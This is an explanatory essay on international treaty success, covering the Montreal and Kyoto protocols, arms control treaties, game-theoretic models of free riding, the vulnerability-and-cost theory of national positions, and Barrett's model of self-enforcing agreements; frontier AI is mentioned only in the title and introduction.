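# Why some environmental and security treaties succeed, and what the theories predict for frontier AI

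## What makes a treaty a success and why success is hard

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States have used treaties to protect the ozone layer, divide catches of fish and seals, and limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with uneven results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1997 many of the same governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, but global emissions kept rising. Political scientists and economists have explained the difference in several ways. People who want limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, often cite these treaties as precedents.

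### No authority above states

A national court can make a firm pay damages for breaking a contract, but no court has that power over states. Although an injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, nobody can make the accused state appear or bear a penalty if it loses, as the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) explains in an introduction to environmental treaties.

The law of treaties is based on consent. The preamble of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) affirms free consent, good faith and the rule that states must keep the agreements they make. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted them, so a state that never joins breaks no rule. Many treaties also let members leave after giving notice. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett stresses that custom obliges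 states to honour the treaties they sign but does not oblige them to sign.

Enforcement is still possible where the injured party can punish only the offender. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against it. The European Union then drew up retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, timed for the run-up to a presidential election, and the United States dropped its tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, contrasts this with the atmosphere, where a country that answers a neighbour's pollution by polluting more harms everyone, including itself, so its threat to do so is hard to believe.

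### The treaties

The Montreal Protocol grew out of a 1974 hypothesis by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland. They proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and eye damage. According to Jehn's 2026 blog post on the protocol's history, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries then regulated early, while Japan, France, Britain and other large producers held back. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that required no cuts. The same year British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far larger than anyone had expected. The Montreal agreement of 1987 committed industrial countries to cut CFCs by half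 before the end of the century. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000 and set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved industrial countries' deadline up to 1996. Every country has since joined the protocol.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the emissions of 38 industrial and formerly communist countries to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. It set no limits for developing countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

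The 1985 sulphur protocol dealt with acid rain. About twenty European states and Canada agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the flow of sulphur across their borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain and the United States did not join.

The fur seal treaty of 1911 had only four parties: the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada. Hunters were shooting seals in the open sea faster than the herds could breed. According to Barrett's lecture *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, the treaty worked because it banned hunting at sea, divided the catch among the parties, enforced both participation and compliance, and deterred newcomers from entering the trade.

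Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their nuclear facilities. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, has a standing inspectorate, and its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023.

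New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally. By November, President Trump was pressing for a treaty with both Russia and China, but China was resisting, according to *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (Outlook India, 2026).

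### Three meanings of success

Whether these treaties succeeded depends on whether success means participation (joining a treaty), compliance (keeping its terms) or effectiveness (the treaty's effect on the problem). In a survey of the economics of such agreements, Finus (2004) notes that one can judge effectiveness only against a benchmark. The obvious benchmark is what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody observes.

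The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, Kyoto's parent treaty, has almost perfect participation and compliance. When Barrett reviewed it in 2008, only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia had not joined, and every member was in compliance. But members had few obligations to meet, because the convention did not require any of them to reduce emissions.

Kyoto is a harder case. Using the final emissions data, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that every party with a target met it. Nine of the 36 countries that took part in full emitted more than their limits and complied by buying credits from elsewhere. Together the parties beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Of this, 2.2 billion was "hot air", the surplus created by setting limits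 far above what the shrunken economies of the former Soviet bloc were going to emit. Ukraine was allowed to emit as much as in its base year, but by 2005 its emissions were already 55% below that level. The compliance record also leaves out the countries most likely to have missed their targets. Canada had promised a 6% cut, was 25% above its base year in 2005, and left. Climate Home News' *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster* acknowledges this omission while defending the treaty. The defence rests on the treaty's effect on emissions. Climate Policy's *Kyoto Protocol Countries Achieved Full Compliance with Targets* (2016) summarises an editorial that put European and Japanese emissions at least 20% below projections made after 1997. But there was a deep recession in the same years, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the treaty.

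The United States and Russia complied well with New START's central limits for most of the treaty's life. In the American compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, officials judged only that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of that year. But the treaty has since lapsed, while the Montreal Protocol's cuts have no end date.

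It is easy to write a treaty that does well on one or two of these measures, but Barrett argues that improving one tends to weaken another. When the United States announced that it would not ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan worried about leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries outside the treaty. They made their own ratification conditional on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. The negotiators agreed, which kept both countries in the treaty but reduced its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would do without it. Tougher penalties can also reduce depth, because states that expect punishment will bargain for terms they cannot fail to meet.

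### Free riding

Environmental treaties supply public goods, such as an intact ozone layer. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a public good, and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. Each country therefore has a reason to free ride, that is, to benefit from others' restraint without restraining itself.

A small example from Barrett's 1998 paper illustrates the problem. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 4 and brings a benefit of 3 to every country, itself included. With five countries, one cut costs 4 and yields 15 in all. If all five cut, each ends up with 11; if none does, each gets 0. Yet a country that alone refuses to cut gets 12, because it benefits from the other four cuts at no cost. Each country does better by 1 if it refuses, whatever the rest do. Formal models of how many countries will sign a treaty under such conditions give mostly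 discouraging results.

Early climate policy followed this logic closely. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. No particular country was responsible for meeting the global target, and by 2004 emissions had risen by 32%. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each adopted the 20% cut as a national target, but none met it.

Finus uses "free riding" for both staying out of a treaty and breaking it after joining, while Barrett uses it only for staying out and treats cheating as a separate problem. The distinction matters because a state that dislikes a treaty's terms can usually avoid them lawfully by not joining.

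### Three games

Cooperation can fail for reasons other than free riding. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Game theory and climate diplomacy* (DeCanio and Fremstad, 2013) classifies the possible games between two powers that each choose whether to abate their pollution or keep polluting. Of the 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, it identifies 25 that could describe the climate problem. A treaty must do very different things in three of these games, which are familiar from much older work.

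Each cell in the tables below shows country A's ranking of the outcome, then country B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

The prisoner's dilemma is free riding between two:

| | B abates | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A abates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A pollutes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 (stable) |

A prefers to pollute whether B abates (4 rather than 3) or pollutes (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both pollute and end with 2 when they could have had 3. A promise to abate does not help, because each side gains by breaking it, so the treaty has to change the payoffs. If the ranks were sums of money, a fine of 2 for polluting would make abating the better choice, but no authority above the parties can collect it, so they must be willing to impose it on each other. They could instead pay a country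 to stay in, but DeCanio and Fremstad see two weaknesses in this. A country that expects payment has an incentive to threaten to leave, and great powers that care about relative strength may reject a deal that benefits a rival more.

The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, differs in one respect. Each country now likes joint abatement best, better even than polluting while the other abates:

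| | B abates | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A abates | 4, 4 (stable) | 1, 3 |
| A pollutes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 (stable) |

Here no government gains by polluting if the other abates. But one that doesn't trust the other to abate may still pollute, because polluting guarantees it at least 2 and abating alone brings 1. A treaty can overcome this mistrust by letting each side see what the other is doing, or by taking effect only when enough states have ratified, and it then needs no penalties.

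Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses:

| | B abates | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A abates | 3, 3 | 2, 4 (stable) |
| A pollutes | 4, 2 (stable) | 1, 1 |

Joint pollution is now the worst outcome for both countries, so each would rather give way than have both pollute, but would much prefer that the other gave way. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* points out that a country able to commit itself to business as usual would force the other to act. The danger is that both can try this. A treaty for this game must settle who bears the burden and then keep either side from backsliding. Barrett finds the same structure in the decision to join a treaty, even when the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Every state would prefer to stay out, but if too few have joined,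 an outsider gains by joining.

A small change in how countries rank the possible outcomes can turn one of these games into another. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, shows that swapping the order of each country's two best outcomes turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, and that swapping the two worst turns it into chicken. A penalty for cheating could produce the first swap. News that the harm is graver than governments had thought could produce either. DeCanio and Fremstad hold that the climate game depends largely on how governments read the science. Governments that see a threat to civilisation are in an assurance game. But if they care more about beating their rivals than about anything else, even survival, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. For its richest members, Montreal may have been none of these three games. Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*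 that cutting CFCs would have left the United States better off even if no other country had cut them.

### Five explanations

The five explanations of treaty success that matter here differ mainly over what sets these payoffs and who can change them. The simplest is that a state's position depends on how much it would suffer from the harm and what it would give up by cutting back. Economists who study treaty design, Barrett among them, ask whether the terms leave any state better off outside the treaty or in breach of it. Others give much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol to the chemical industry, and would first ask whether some producer has a replacement to sell. A fourth group asks whether the treaty has the support of a hegemon, a state powerful enough to supply an international order itself or make others contribute to it. For weapons treaties, where secret cheating can be fatal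 to the side that complies, the first question is whether each party can inspect the other without learning too much.

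## The view that costs and exposure to harm decide

Governments that face the same environmental problem often want very different treaties. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta (1994) trace these differences to each country's vulnerability, or how much it would suffer if nobody acted, and its abatement cost, or what it would give up by cutting back the harmful activity. They expect governments to seek stricter rules when their countries are more vulnerable and have lower abatement costs.

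### Four types of state

Rating each country high or low on both variables gives four types:

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High abatement cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers lead the demand for strict rules, and draggers resist them. Bystanders could afford the cuts but would gain little from them, while intermediates would gain a lot but pay heavily. In *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements*, Sprinz (1992) expects both groups to fall between pushers and draggers in their willingness to support strict rules, and does not rank one above the other.

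The types do not follow the usual division between rich and poor countries. According to *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002), small island states in the climate talks feared rising seas and wanted action, while most other developing countries doubted the need for it. Among the rich countries, the United States tended to act as a dragger, citing high costs and scientific uncertainty.

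A country can change type if new technology lowers its abatement cost. It moves up a row in the table, so an intermediate becomes a pusher and a dragger becomes a bystander. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect both to accept stricter rules than they wanted before. Lower costs give a former dragger less reason to resist, but it still expects little harm, so it needs some other motive to campaign for a treaty, such as having pollution-control equipment to sell. Payments from abroad can have the same effect as cheaper technology. Finland, for example, was willing to help pay to deal with pollution in the Russian regions next to its border.

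### The tests on ozone and acid rain

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta applied the table to the Montreal Protocol and the 1985 sulphur protocol. To compare countries of different sizes, they expressed abatement cost as a share of national income. They then divided the countries into high and low groups, using an average or some other threshold as the cutoff.

For ozone, they measured vulnerability by skin cancer rates. This measure is rough because skin cancer has other causes, and there were too few countries to separate these out statistically. They also judged vulnerability by what governments could have known in the early 1980s, before it became clear that ozone loss was worst near the poles.

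The ozone predictions largely held, but two important countries did not fit. The theory classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. Falling costs may explain part of West Germany's change. When its government announced around 1990 that it would phase out CFCs by 1995, it had already concluded that alternatives were close to commercial use for nearly every purpose. But this was about three years after Montreal, so falling costs explain West Germany's later enthusiasm better than its change of position in 1987.

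Cass Sunstein's argument that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even alone makes it look like a pusher. A country's costs can be high compared with other countries' costs and still be small compared with the damage that the cuts prevent. The table doesn't show this because it rates costs and exposure to harm separately, each as high or low.

For acid rain, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured vulnerability with maps of critical loads, the levels of pollution below which an ecosystem shows no damage. They took costs from estimates of what each European country would pay to control sulphur dioxide. The maps dated from 1991, six years after the protocol, and by then countries had cut their emissions by different amounts. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta called using these maps a second-best solution, but argued that the cuts had not much improved the ecosystems and that simply dividing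 countries into high and low vulnerability would reduce the error.

For the sulphur protocol, the theory explained only the pushers. It predicted that bystanders, intermediates and draggers would behave differently from one another, but most of them were passive. One likely reason is that the protocol asked every party for the same 30% cut. A badly damaged country with high costs might have liked its upwind neighbours to cut their sulphur, but it could not ask for this treaty without accepting the same cut at home. A country with low costs and little damage had no reason to press for the treaty. If so, a government needs both high vulnerability and low costs before it will press for a treaty, and having only one of them does not lead it to push even moderately.

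The two variables may not be equally important either. *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors* (Sprinz 1992), a separate analysis of acid rain policy, found that support for regulation was more closely related to its cost and to access to technology than to exposure to pollution from abroad. Some later writers have proposed dropping vulnerability from the theory. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that a theory based on cost alone could not explain why any country would accept an expensive remedy.

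### Tests on climate policy

Climate change is a harder test, because other researchers chose the measures. Rowlands (1995), in *Explaining national climate change policies*, applied the theory to 24 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. He measured vulnerability by the expected effects of sea-level rise and of climate change on farming. For costs, he used three earlier studies and filled the gaps with projections of each country's energy needs and its scope for switching fuels. He predicted whether each government would work for an agreement, resist one or stay passive. He was right about 11 of the 24 countries, while random guessing would have got about eight right.

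The Paris Agreement of 2015 allows a much larger test, because each member sets its own emissions pledge and so reveals how much it is willing to do. In an undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement*, Schuster (2018) placed 116 countries in the table. Schuster measured vulnerability with an index from the University of Notre Dame, and cost by the carbon dioxide a country emitted per dollar of national income. Schuster then ranked the pledges by how far they exceeded or fell short of each country's fair share, and divided the ranking into four equal groups, from draggers to pushers.

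The prediction was exactly right for 37 countries, or 32%, compared with 25% expected by chance. It was off by one group for another 42, which Schuster counts as rough matches, raising the success rate to 68%. But given the group sizes, random guesses would be right or off by one group about 63% of the time. On this evidence, knowing which of the four types a country belongs to helps very little in predicting its pledge.

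Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum (2019), in *The domestic politics of international climate commitments*, asked whether vulnerability and dependence on fossil fuels went with more or less ambitious pledges, without using the four types. They held other national characteristics constant and scored each pledge by the global warming that would follow if every country made a comparable effort. Across 149 countries with full data, a vulnerability score 1% higher went with a pledge about 0.9% more ambitious. An extra 1% of national income from coal went with a pledge consistent with roughly one more degree of warming. Income from oil and gas made almost no difference.

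These results fit the theory, but the vulnerability result is fragile. It was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. When Tørstad and colleagues replaced their measure of ambition with one that covered 53 countries, the effect changed sign, perhaps because few of those countries were highly vulnerable. The negative effect of coal was more stable, although it was not statistically significant in the smallest sample, of 28 countries.

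The two Paris studies also classify some governments differently. Schuster's scoring made China and South Africa pushers, but the theory had predicted draggers, so they were among the theory's worst failures. Tørstad and colleagues put both among the countries with the least ambitious pledges, which would make the theory right about them. Schuster's score gave countries credit for low emissions since 1850. Tørstad and colleagues judged each country by whichever of three fairness principles was most lenient to it, and counted past emissions only from 1990. Pledges are therefore an uncertain guide to governments' positions, and some of the theory's apparent failures may be errors in measuring those positions.

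Schuster's measure of cost has a similar problem. It treats a country as high-cost if it emits a lot of carbon for each dollar it earns. Such a country may face a painful transition, or it may be using old, wasteful plants that it could replace cheaply.

### From negotiation to compliance

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta later extended the theory to what happens after the negotiations. They assumed that a country keeps its type, and that the same costs and dangers that shaped its bargaining position also affect how far it follows the rules. This applies even to countries that do not join:

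| Type | Expected compliance if it joins | Expected compliance if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | Full, or beyond what the treaty requires | Medium to full |
| Intermediate | Medium | Low |
| Bystander | Medium | Low |
| Dragger | None to low | None |

Some of these combinations sound odd but have plausible explanations. A pusher may refuse to join because its voters think the treaty is too weak, but make most of the cuts anyway. A dragger may join to get money from richer members or to influence the next round of negotiations.

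Sprinz and Vaahtoranta did not test these hypotheses, and the Kyoto Protocol's record is hard to reconcile with them. Its members differed widely in cost and vulnerability, yet all those with targets complied, partly because reluctant countries had won easier terms, stayed out or left. Draggers that can loosen the terms or stay out have little need to break the rules. The extension would work better for a treaty whose obligations were hard to negotiate down or escape.

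### Perceived harm and the experts who explain it

A government can act only on harm that it knows about. West Germany was reluctant to act on acid rain until the early 1980s, when its government and public learned how badly the country's own forests had already suffered.

Some political scientists argue that governments must understand a problem before they can know their interest in solving it. They emphasize epistemic communities, which are networks of specialists who agree on what causes a problem and what policy should follow. Peter Haas's *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) applies this argument to ozone. Nobody could feel the ozone layer thinning, and the danger lay decades ahead, at the end of a chain of chemical reactions that only specialists could work out. Until someone explained this, a government could not know that it had any interest in restricting a refrigerant. In *Healing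 the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, published by the Canadian research institute IISD, one of the scientists behind the original CFC research recalls that they decided to take their findings to policy makers and the news media as well as to other scientists.

In Haas's account, atmospheric scientists and the officials who shared their outlook raised the alarm, collected the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the policies. Above all, they influenced the United States and its largest CFC producer, DuPont, which changed the situation in which every other government and firm had to decide. The strength of this account is that it covers a stage that Sprinz and Vaahtoranta leave out, since they begin with a country that already knows it is vulnerable.

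Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation*, from the same year, applies the idea to nuclear weapons, where it may be stronger still. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories about how one might begin. American strategists and scientists developed such a theory in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and concluded from it that missile defences could make both sides less safe. If one country could shield itself, its rival would build more missiles to get through, and in a crisis each would have more reason to strike first. Soviet leaders at first thought defensive weapons were harmless. The experts persuaded the American government, and their ideas then reached Moscow through scientific contacts and official talks. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly restricted such defences. An analyst listing Soviet interests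 in 1960 would probably have counted missile defence as protection from harm, but by 1972 both governments treated it as a source of danger.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept part of this objection. They agree that vulnerability alone may not produce a response, and that a perception of risk informed by science is what matters. They add that if China came to a graver view of what rising seas would do to its low-lying coast, the theory would predict that it would favour cuts in emissions. But they deny that knowledge can replace interest, because governments with access to the same science still disagree. In the mid-1980s Britain, France and Japan had the same evidence on CFCs as the United States, yet they held back. Schuster notes that the United States has a strong community of climate scientists, which has often failed to persuade its government to act.

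Adler's case is open to a similar reply. Missile defences in that period were expensive and easy to overwhelm, so both governments could have given them up to save money. But cost does not explain why they thought a treaty was necessary, since either could have saved the money on its own. To see the need for a treaty, they had to believe that one side's defences endangered the other.

The concession weakens the theory by making it harder to test. Researchers can measure skin cancer and sea levels without knowing what a government wants. If they measure perceived vulnerability instead, they may end up inferring it from the government's policy, and the test could then hardly contradict the theory. A fair test needs evidence of what officials believed before they took a position, such as internal assessments. The researcher Yasuko Kawashima's interviews in five industrial countries, published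 in 1997, come closer to this. Respondents everywhere except in the United States expressed concern about the effects of climate change, while the Americans stressed the cost of cutting emissions, as the theory would predict. But in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, respondents also said that political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the costs or the evidence of harm.

### Divided governments

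The theory treats each state as having a single set of interests. But within a country, some people profit from pollution, others suffer from it, and some sell the equipment that reduces it, and they seldom have equal influence. Britain's Department of the Environment was willing to sign the sulphur protocol, but the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, overruled it. Falkner (2005) points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that large chemical firms helped shape their governments' positions in the ozone talks.

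If the costs of a treaty fall mainly on a few industries, governments with the dirtiest industries seem likely to oppose it. *Political Economy of Climate Change Policy* (2022) reports that a high concentration of carbon-intensive industry holds back climate policy. Genovese (2019), in *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade*, argues that this depends on whether the industry is open to international trade. A heavily polluting firm that faces foreign competition may be unable to absorb the cost of new rules, particularly if its rivals are in countries without them, while a polluting firm with a sheltered home market is at less risk. Among firms that pollute little, exposure to trade can increase support for strict rules, since these may hurt their competitors more.

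An industry's emissions alone do not always predict whether it will support international limits. Serbia's electric power industry polluted heavily but exported little, and it supported limits, hoping to gain access to the European Union's carbon market, which had a glut of cheap permits. Indonesia's association of forest companies was relatively clean but worried about foreign competitors, and it delayed decisions on liability for deforestation.

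Genovese tested the argument on eight years of statements by business associations at the United Nations climate talks, and on reports that governments submitted between 2001 and 2011. Governments were less likely to support cooperation when their trade-oriented industries had high emissions. As emissions rose, associations from trade-dependent sectors made vaguer statements than those from sheltered sectors. This evidence on businesses is less direct, because vagueness may conceal opposition but may also reflect disagreement among an association's members.

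If Genovese is right, predictions based only on a country's total abatement cost will be wrong for some countries. Two governments can face the same total cost and take different positions because in one country the cost falls on firms that cannot pass it on. This could be one reason Rowlands's and Schuster's predictions, which relied on national figures, were wrong so often.

The role of voters is less clear. *Political Economy of Climate Change Policy* finds that countries where people know more about climate change have more effective policies, whether or not they are democracies. Tørstad and colleagues find more ambitious pledges in democracies, and no link between a country's pledge and public support for action under the Paris Agreement. But they had data on public support for only about 40 countries, and large majorities were in favour in all of them, so there was little variation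 in support that could have explained differences in pledges.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta defend their theory as a first estimate of where many countries will stand. They argue that anyone who adds factors such as parties, lobbies or leaders should show that these improve the predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. That standard is reasonable, and Genovese's study partly meets it. But the original theory should be held to it too, and in the climate tests its predictions were not much better than guessing.

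### Why positions are easier to predict than outcomes

The theory has no rule for turning many national positions into one result, so even perfect knowledge of what each government wants would not be enough to predict what treaty they will make or what it will achieve. Pushers may be numerous but cause little of the pollution. Most of the countries that Tørstad and colleagues rate as most ambitious are in Africa, and they rate China, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the least ambitious. Vulnerable countries got a 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement, but most of the emissions that will decide whether the world meets it come from other countries.

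The labels are also relative, because Sprinz and Vaahtoranta call a country's costs high or low by comparison with other countries facing the same problem. There will therefore nearly always be some pushers and some draggers, even if the cuts would be cheap for everyone or ruinous for everyone. They suggest measuring costs and vulnerability on one scale across many environmental problems. This would show whether a particular negotiation had unusually many pushers, and so whether strict rules were likely.

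A pusher can also sincerely want a strict treaty and still free ride on other countries' cuts. The four European governments that adopted the Toronto target as their own all missed it.

Emissions can fall for reasons unrelated to a government's position on a treaty. *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities* (Forster, 2010), a student paper on the sulphur protocols, notes that ten countries had already exceeded the 30% target by 1985, the year of the first protocol. Britain refused to sign, but an industrial recession later helped it reach the target anyway. Anyone who judged the theory by British emissions would mistake Britain for a supporter and conclude that the theory was wrong to class it as an opponent.

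Costs and vulnerability can change after negotiations begin. The fund that the Montreal parties set up in 1990 lowered the cost of joining for poorer countries, which changed one of the two variables that are supposed to explain why countries join. A treaty can also make staying out more expensive.

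## The view that a treaty must enforce itself

The parties to a treaty write its terms, so they can try to remove the incentive to leave or break it. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if, without an outside authority to compel anyone, no party gains by leaving or breaking it and no outsider gains by joining. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, gives three conditions for this kind of stability: each party must do better than it would with no treaty, and no party may gain by leaving or by cheating. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, criticises the Kyoto negotiators for concentrating on targets and dates instead of first asking what kind of agreement the parties could enforce.

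### Barrett's model

Barrett's 1998 model needs only simple algebra. There are N identical countries. Each one either cooperates, by cutting its pollution, or defects, by carrying on as before. If z countries cooperate, the payoffs are:

- each country that defects gets bz
- each country that cooperates gets −c + dz

Here c is the cost of a cut, b is what a defector gains from each country that cuts, and d is what a cooperator gains from each country that cuts, itself included. A country always does better by defecting, however many others cooperate. In particular, c is greater than d, so a country that cuts alone loses. But every country gains when others cut, and the total payoff is highest when all do. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Barrett also assumes that d is at least as large as b, which allows for problems where others' cuts are worth more to a country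 that is cutting too.

The earlier example of five countries has b = d = 3 and c = 4. Each country gets 11 if all cut, 12 if it alone refuses and 0 if nobody cuts. If the countries choose only once, none of them cuts.

### Why "defect forever" is not a credible threat

Real governments deal with each other year after year, so they can respond to a defection later. The simplest plan, which game theorists call Grim, is for everyone to cooperate until somebody defects and then to defect forever. In the five-country example, a cheat gets 12 instead of 11 in one round and then 0 instead of 11 in every later round, so a country that cares enough about the future will not cheat. If somebody does cheat and the others stop cutting, no single country can gain by starting again, because cutting alone brings −1. The plan therefore satisfies what Barrett calls individual rationality, meaning that each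 country's part in it is its best choice given what the others do.

General results known as folk theorems show that threats like this can sustain cooperation among any number of patient countries. If nothing else mattered, a treaty among 200 countries would be as secure as one between two.

Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate after a breach. Once the punishment starts, the five countries can expect 0 in every round, but each could have 11 by resuming cooperation. All of them would prefer that, including the four that the cheat exploited. A government considering cheating can foresee this, so the threat does little to deter it. Barrett therefore adds a requirement of collective rationality, under which countries will not stick to a plan if they could agree on another that they all prefer. Parties do reopen treaties, as those to the Montreal Protocol did several times in its first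 ten years.

A punishment is therefore credible only if it leaves the countries that impose it no worse off than if they forgave the cheat. Barrett uses a plan called Getting-Even, in which a country cooperates unless it has defected less often than some other country. If one country cheats for one round, the others defect in the next round while the cheat cooperates alone, and then everyone cooperates again. In the five-country example, the cheat gets 12 and then −1, a total of 11 over the two rounds, when it would have got 22 by cooperating. That loss is enough to deter it, provided that the others do punish.

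While they punish, only the repentant cheat is cutting, so each of the others gets b. If they forgave it and everyone cooperated, each would get −c + dN. They will punish only if b is at least as large as −c + dN, which rearranges to:

N ≤ (b + c)/d

In the example, the limit on how many countries can sustain full cooperation is 7/3, so at most two can. With two countries, the injured one gets 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so it punishes. With five, each injured country gets 3 by punishing and 11 by forgiving, so it forgives.

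Barrett also checks whether a milder punishment, imposed by only some of the injured countries, could raise this limit. In the five-country example, one country could deter the cheat by defecting for a round, and it would get 12 instead of 11. But the other three injured countries would each get 8 instead of 11. They would lose 9 in total while the punisher gained 1, so they could easily pay it not to punish. Barrett shows that no partial punishment of this kind can sustain full cooperation among more countries than Getting-Even can.

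### How many countries sign

In a second version of the model, Barrett separates joining a treaty from keeping it. Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to cut, and the outsiders choose separately. Barrett assumes that every signatory does what the group decides.

Countries that haven't signed never cut. If k countries have signed, each gets −c + dk if they all cut and 0 if none do, so they cut only if k is greater than c/d. The stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above c/d. If one of them left, the rest would stop cutting, and the country that left would lose the benefit of their cuts. If more countries than that have signed, one can leave and the others will still cut.

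In the five-country example, c/d is 4/3, so two countries sign:

| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (stable) | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |

A treaty signed by all five countries would unravel. One country would leave to get 12 instead of 11, another to get 9 instead of 8, and a third to get 6 instead of 5. The last two would stay and get 2 each, because if either left, both would get 0. Together the five countries get 22 out of a possible 55, and each free rider gets three times as much as a signatory. Because the countries are all alike, any three could be the free riders. If they decide one after another, the first three stay out and the last two have to sign.

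The result also holds when countries can choose how much to cut. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two other models and concluded from both that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. FAO gives an example in which ten countries each choose how much to cut, and each extra unit costs more than the last. They would get a combined 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation. Only three sign, which brings the total to 57,200, or about 12% of the possible gain. The three signatories cut three times as much as the outsiders but get 4,600 each, while the outsiders get 6,200. No fourth country joins, because it would then get only 5,600.

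Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, any number of countries may sign, from none to all. But when many sign, the treaty makes little difference to the outcome.

### Large treaties when there is least to gain

The economist Mancur Olson suggested in 1965 that only small groups can sustain full cooperation. Barrett's formula supports this, but it also shows that what counts as small depends on the problem. Four countries can sustain full cooperation when b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10, and 150 can when b = d = 1 and c = 149.

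In the 150-country case, each country pays 149 for its own cut and receives 150 from everybody's cuts, for a net gain of 1. If one country left, the other 149 would have no reason to continue, because each would pay 149 to receive 149. The country that left would then lose its gain of 1. The treaty holds because every member is essential to it, but the countries together spend 22,350 for a total net gain of 150.

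This trade-off is built into the model. A higher cost, c, raises the number of countries that can cooperate but lowers their gain from cooperating, while a higher benefit, d, does the opposite. Punishment is credible only if −c + dN is no greater than b, which means that no country can gain more from the whole treaty than a defector gains from one other country's cut. Barrett concludes that the international system sustains the least cooperation where countries would gain the most from it.

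"Least to gain" here means least relative to the treaty's costs and benefits. Multiplying b, c and d by a million would multiply the gain by a million without changing the limit on membership. A self-enforcing treaty among 150 countries could therefore be worth a great deal of money, as long as its costs were nearly as large as its benefits.

The Montreal Protocol looks like a counterexample, since every country joined it and the benefits were far larger than the costs. Barrett argues that the gains from cooperation were nonetheless small, because industrial countries would have gained by banning CFCs alone, as Sunstein says the United States would have. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites a 1988 US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that put the cost to the United States of carrying out the protocol at $21 billion and the benefit of doing so alone at $1,373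 billion.

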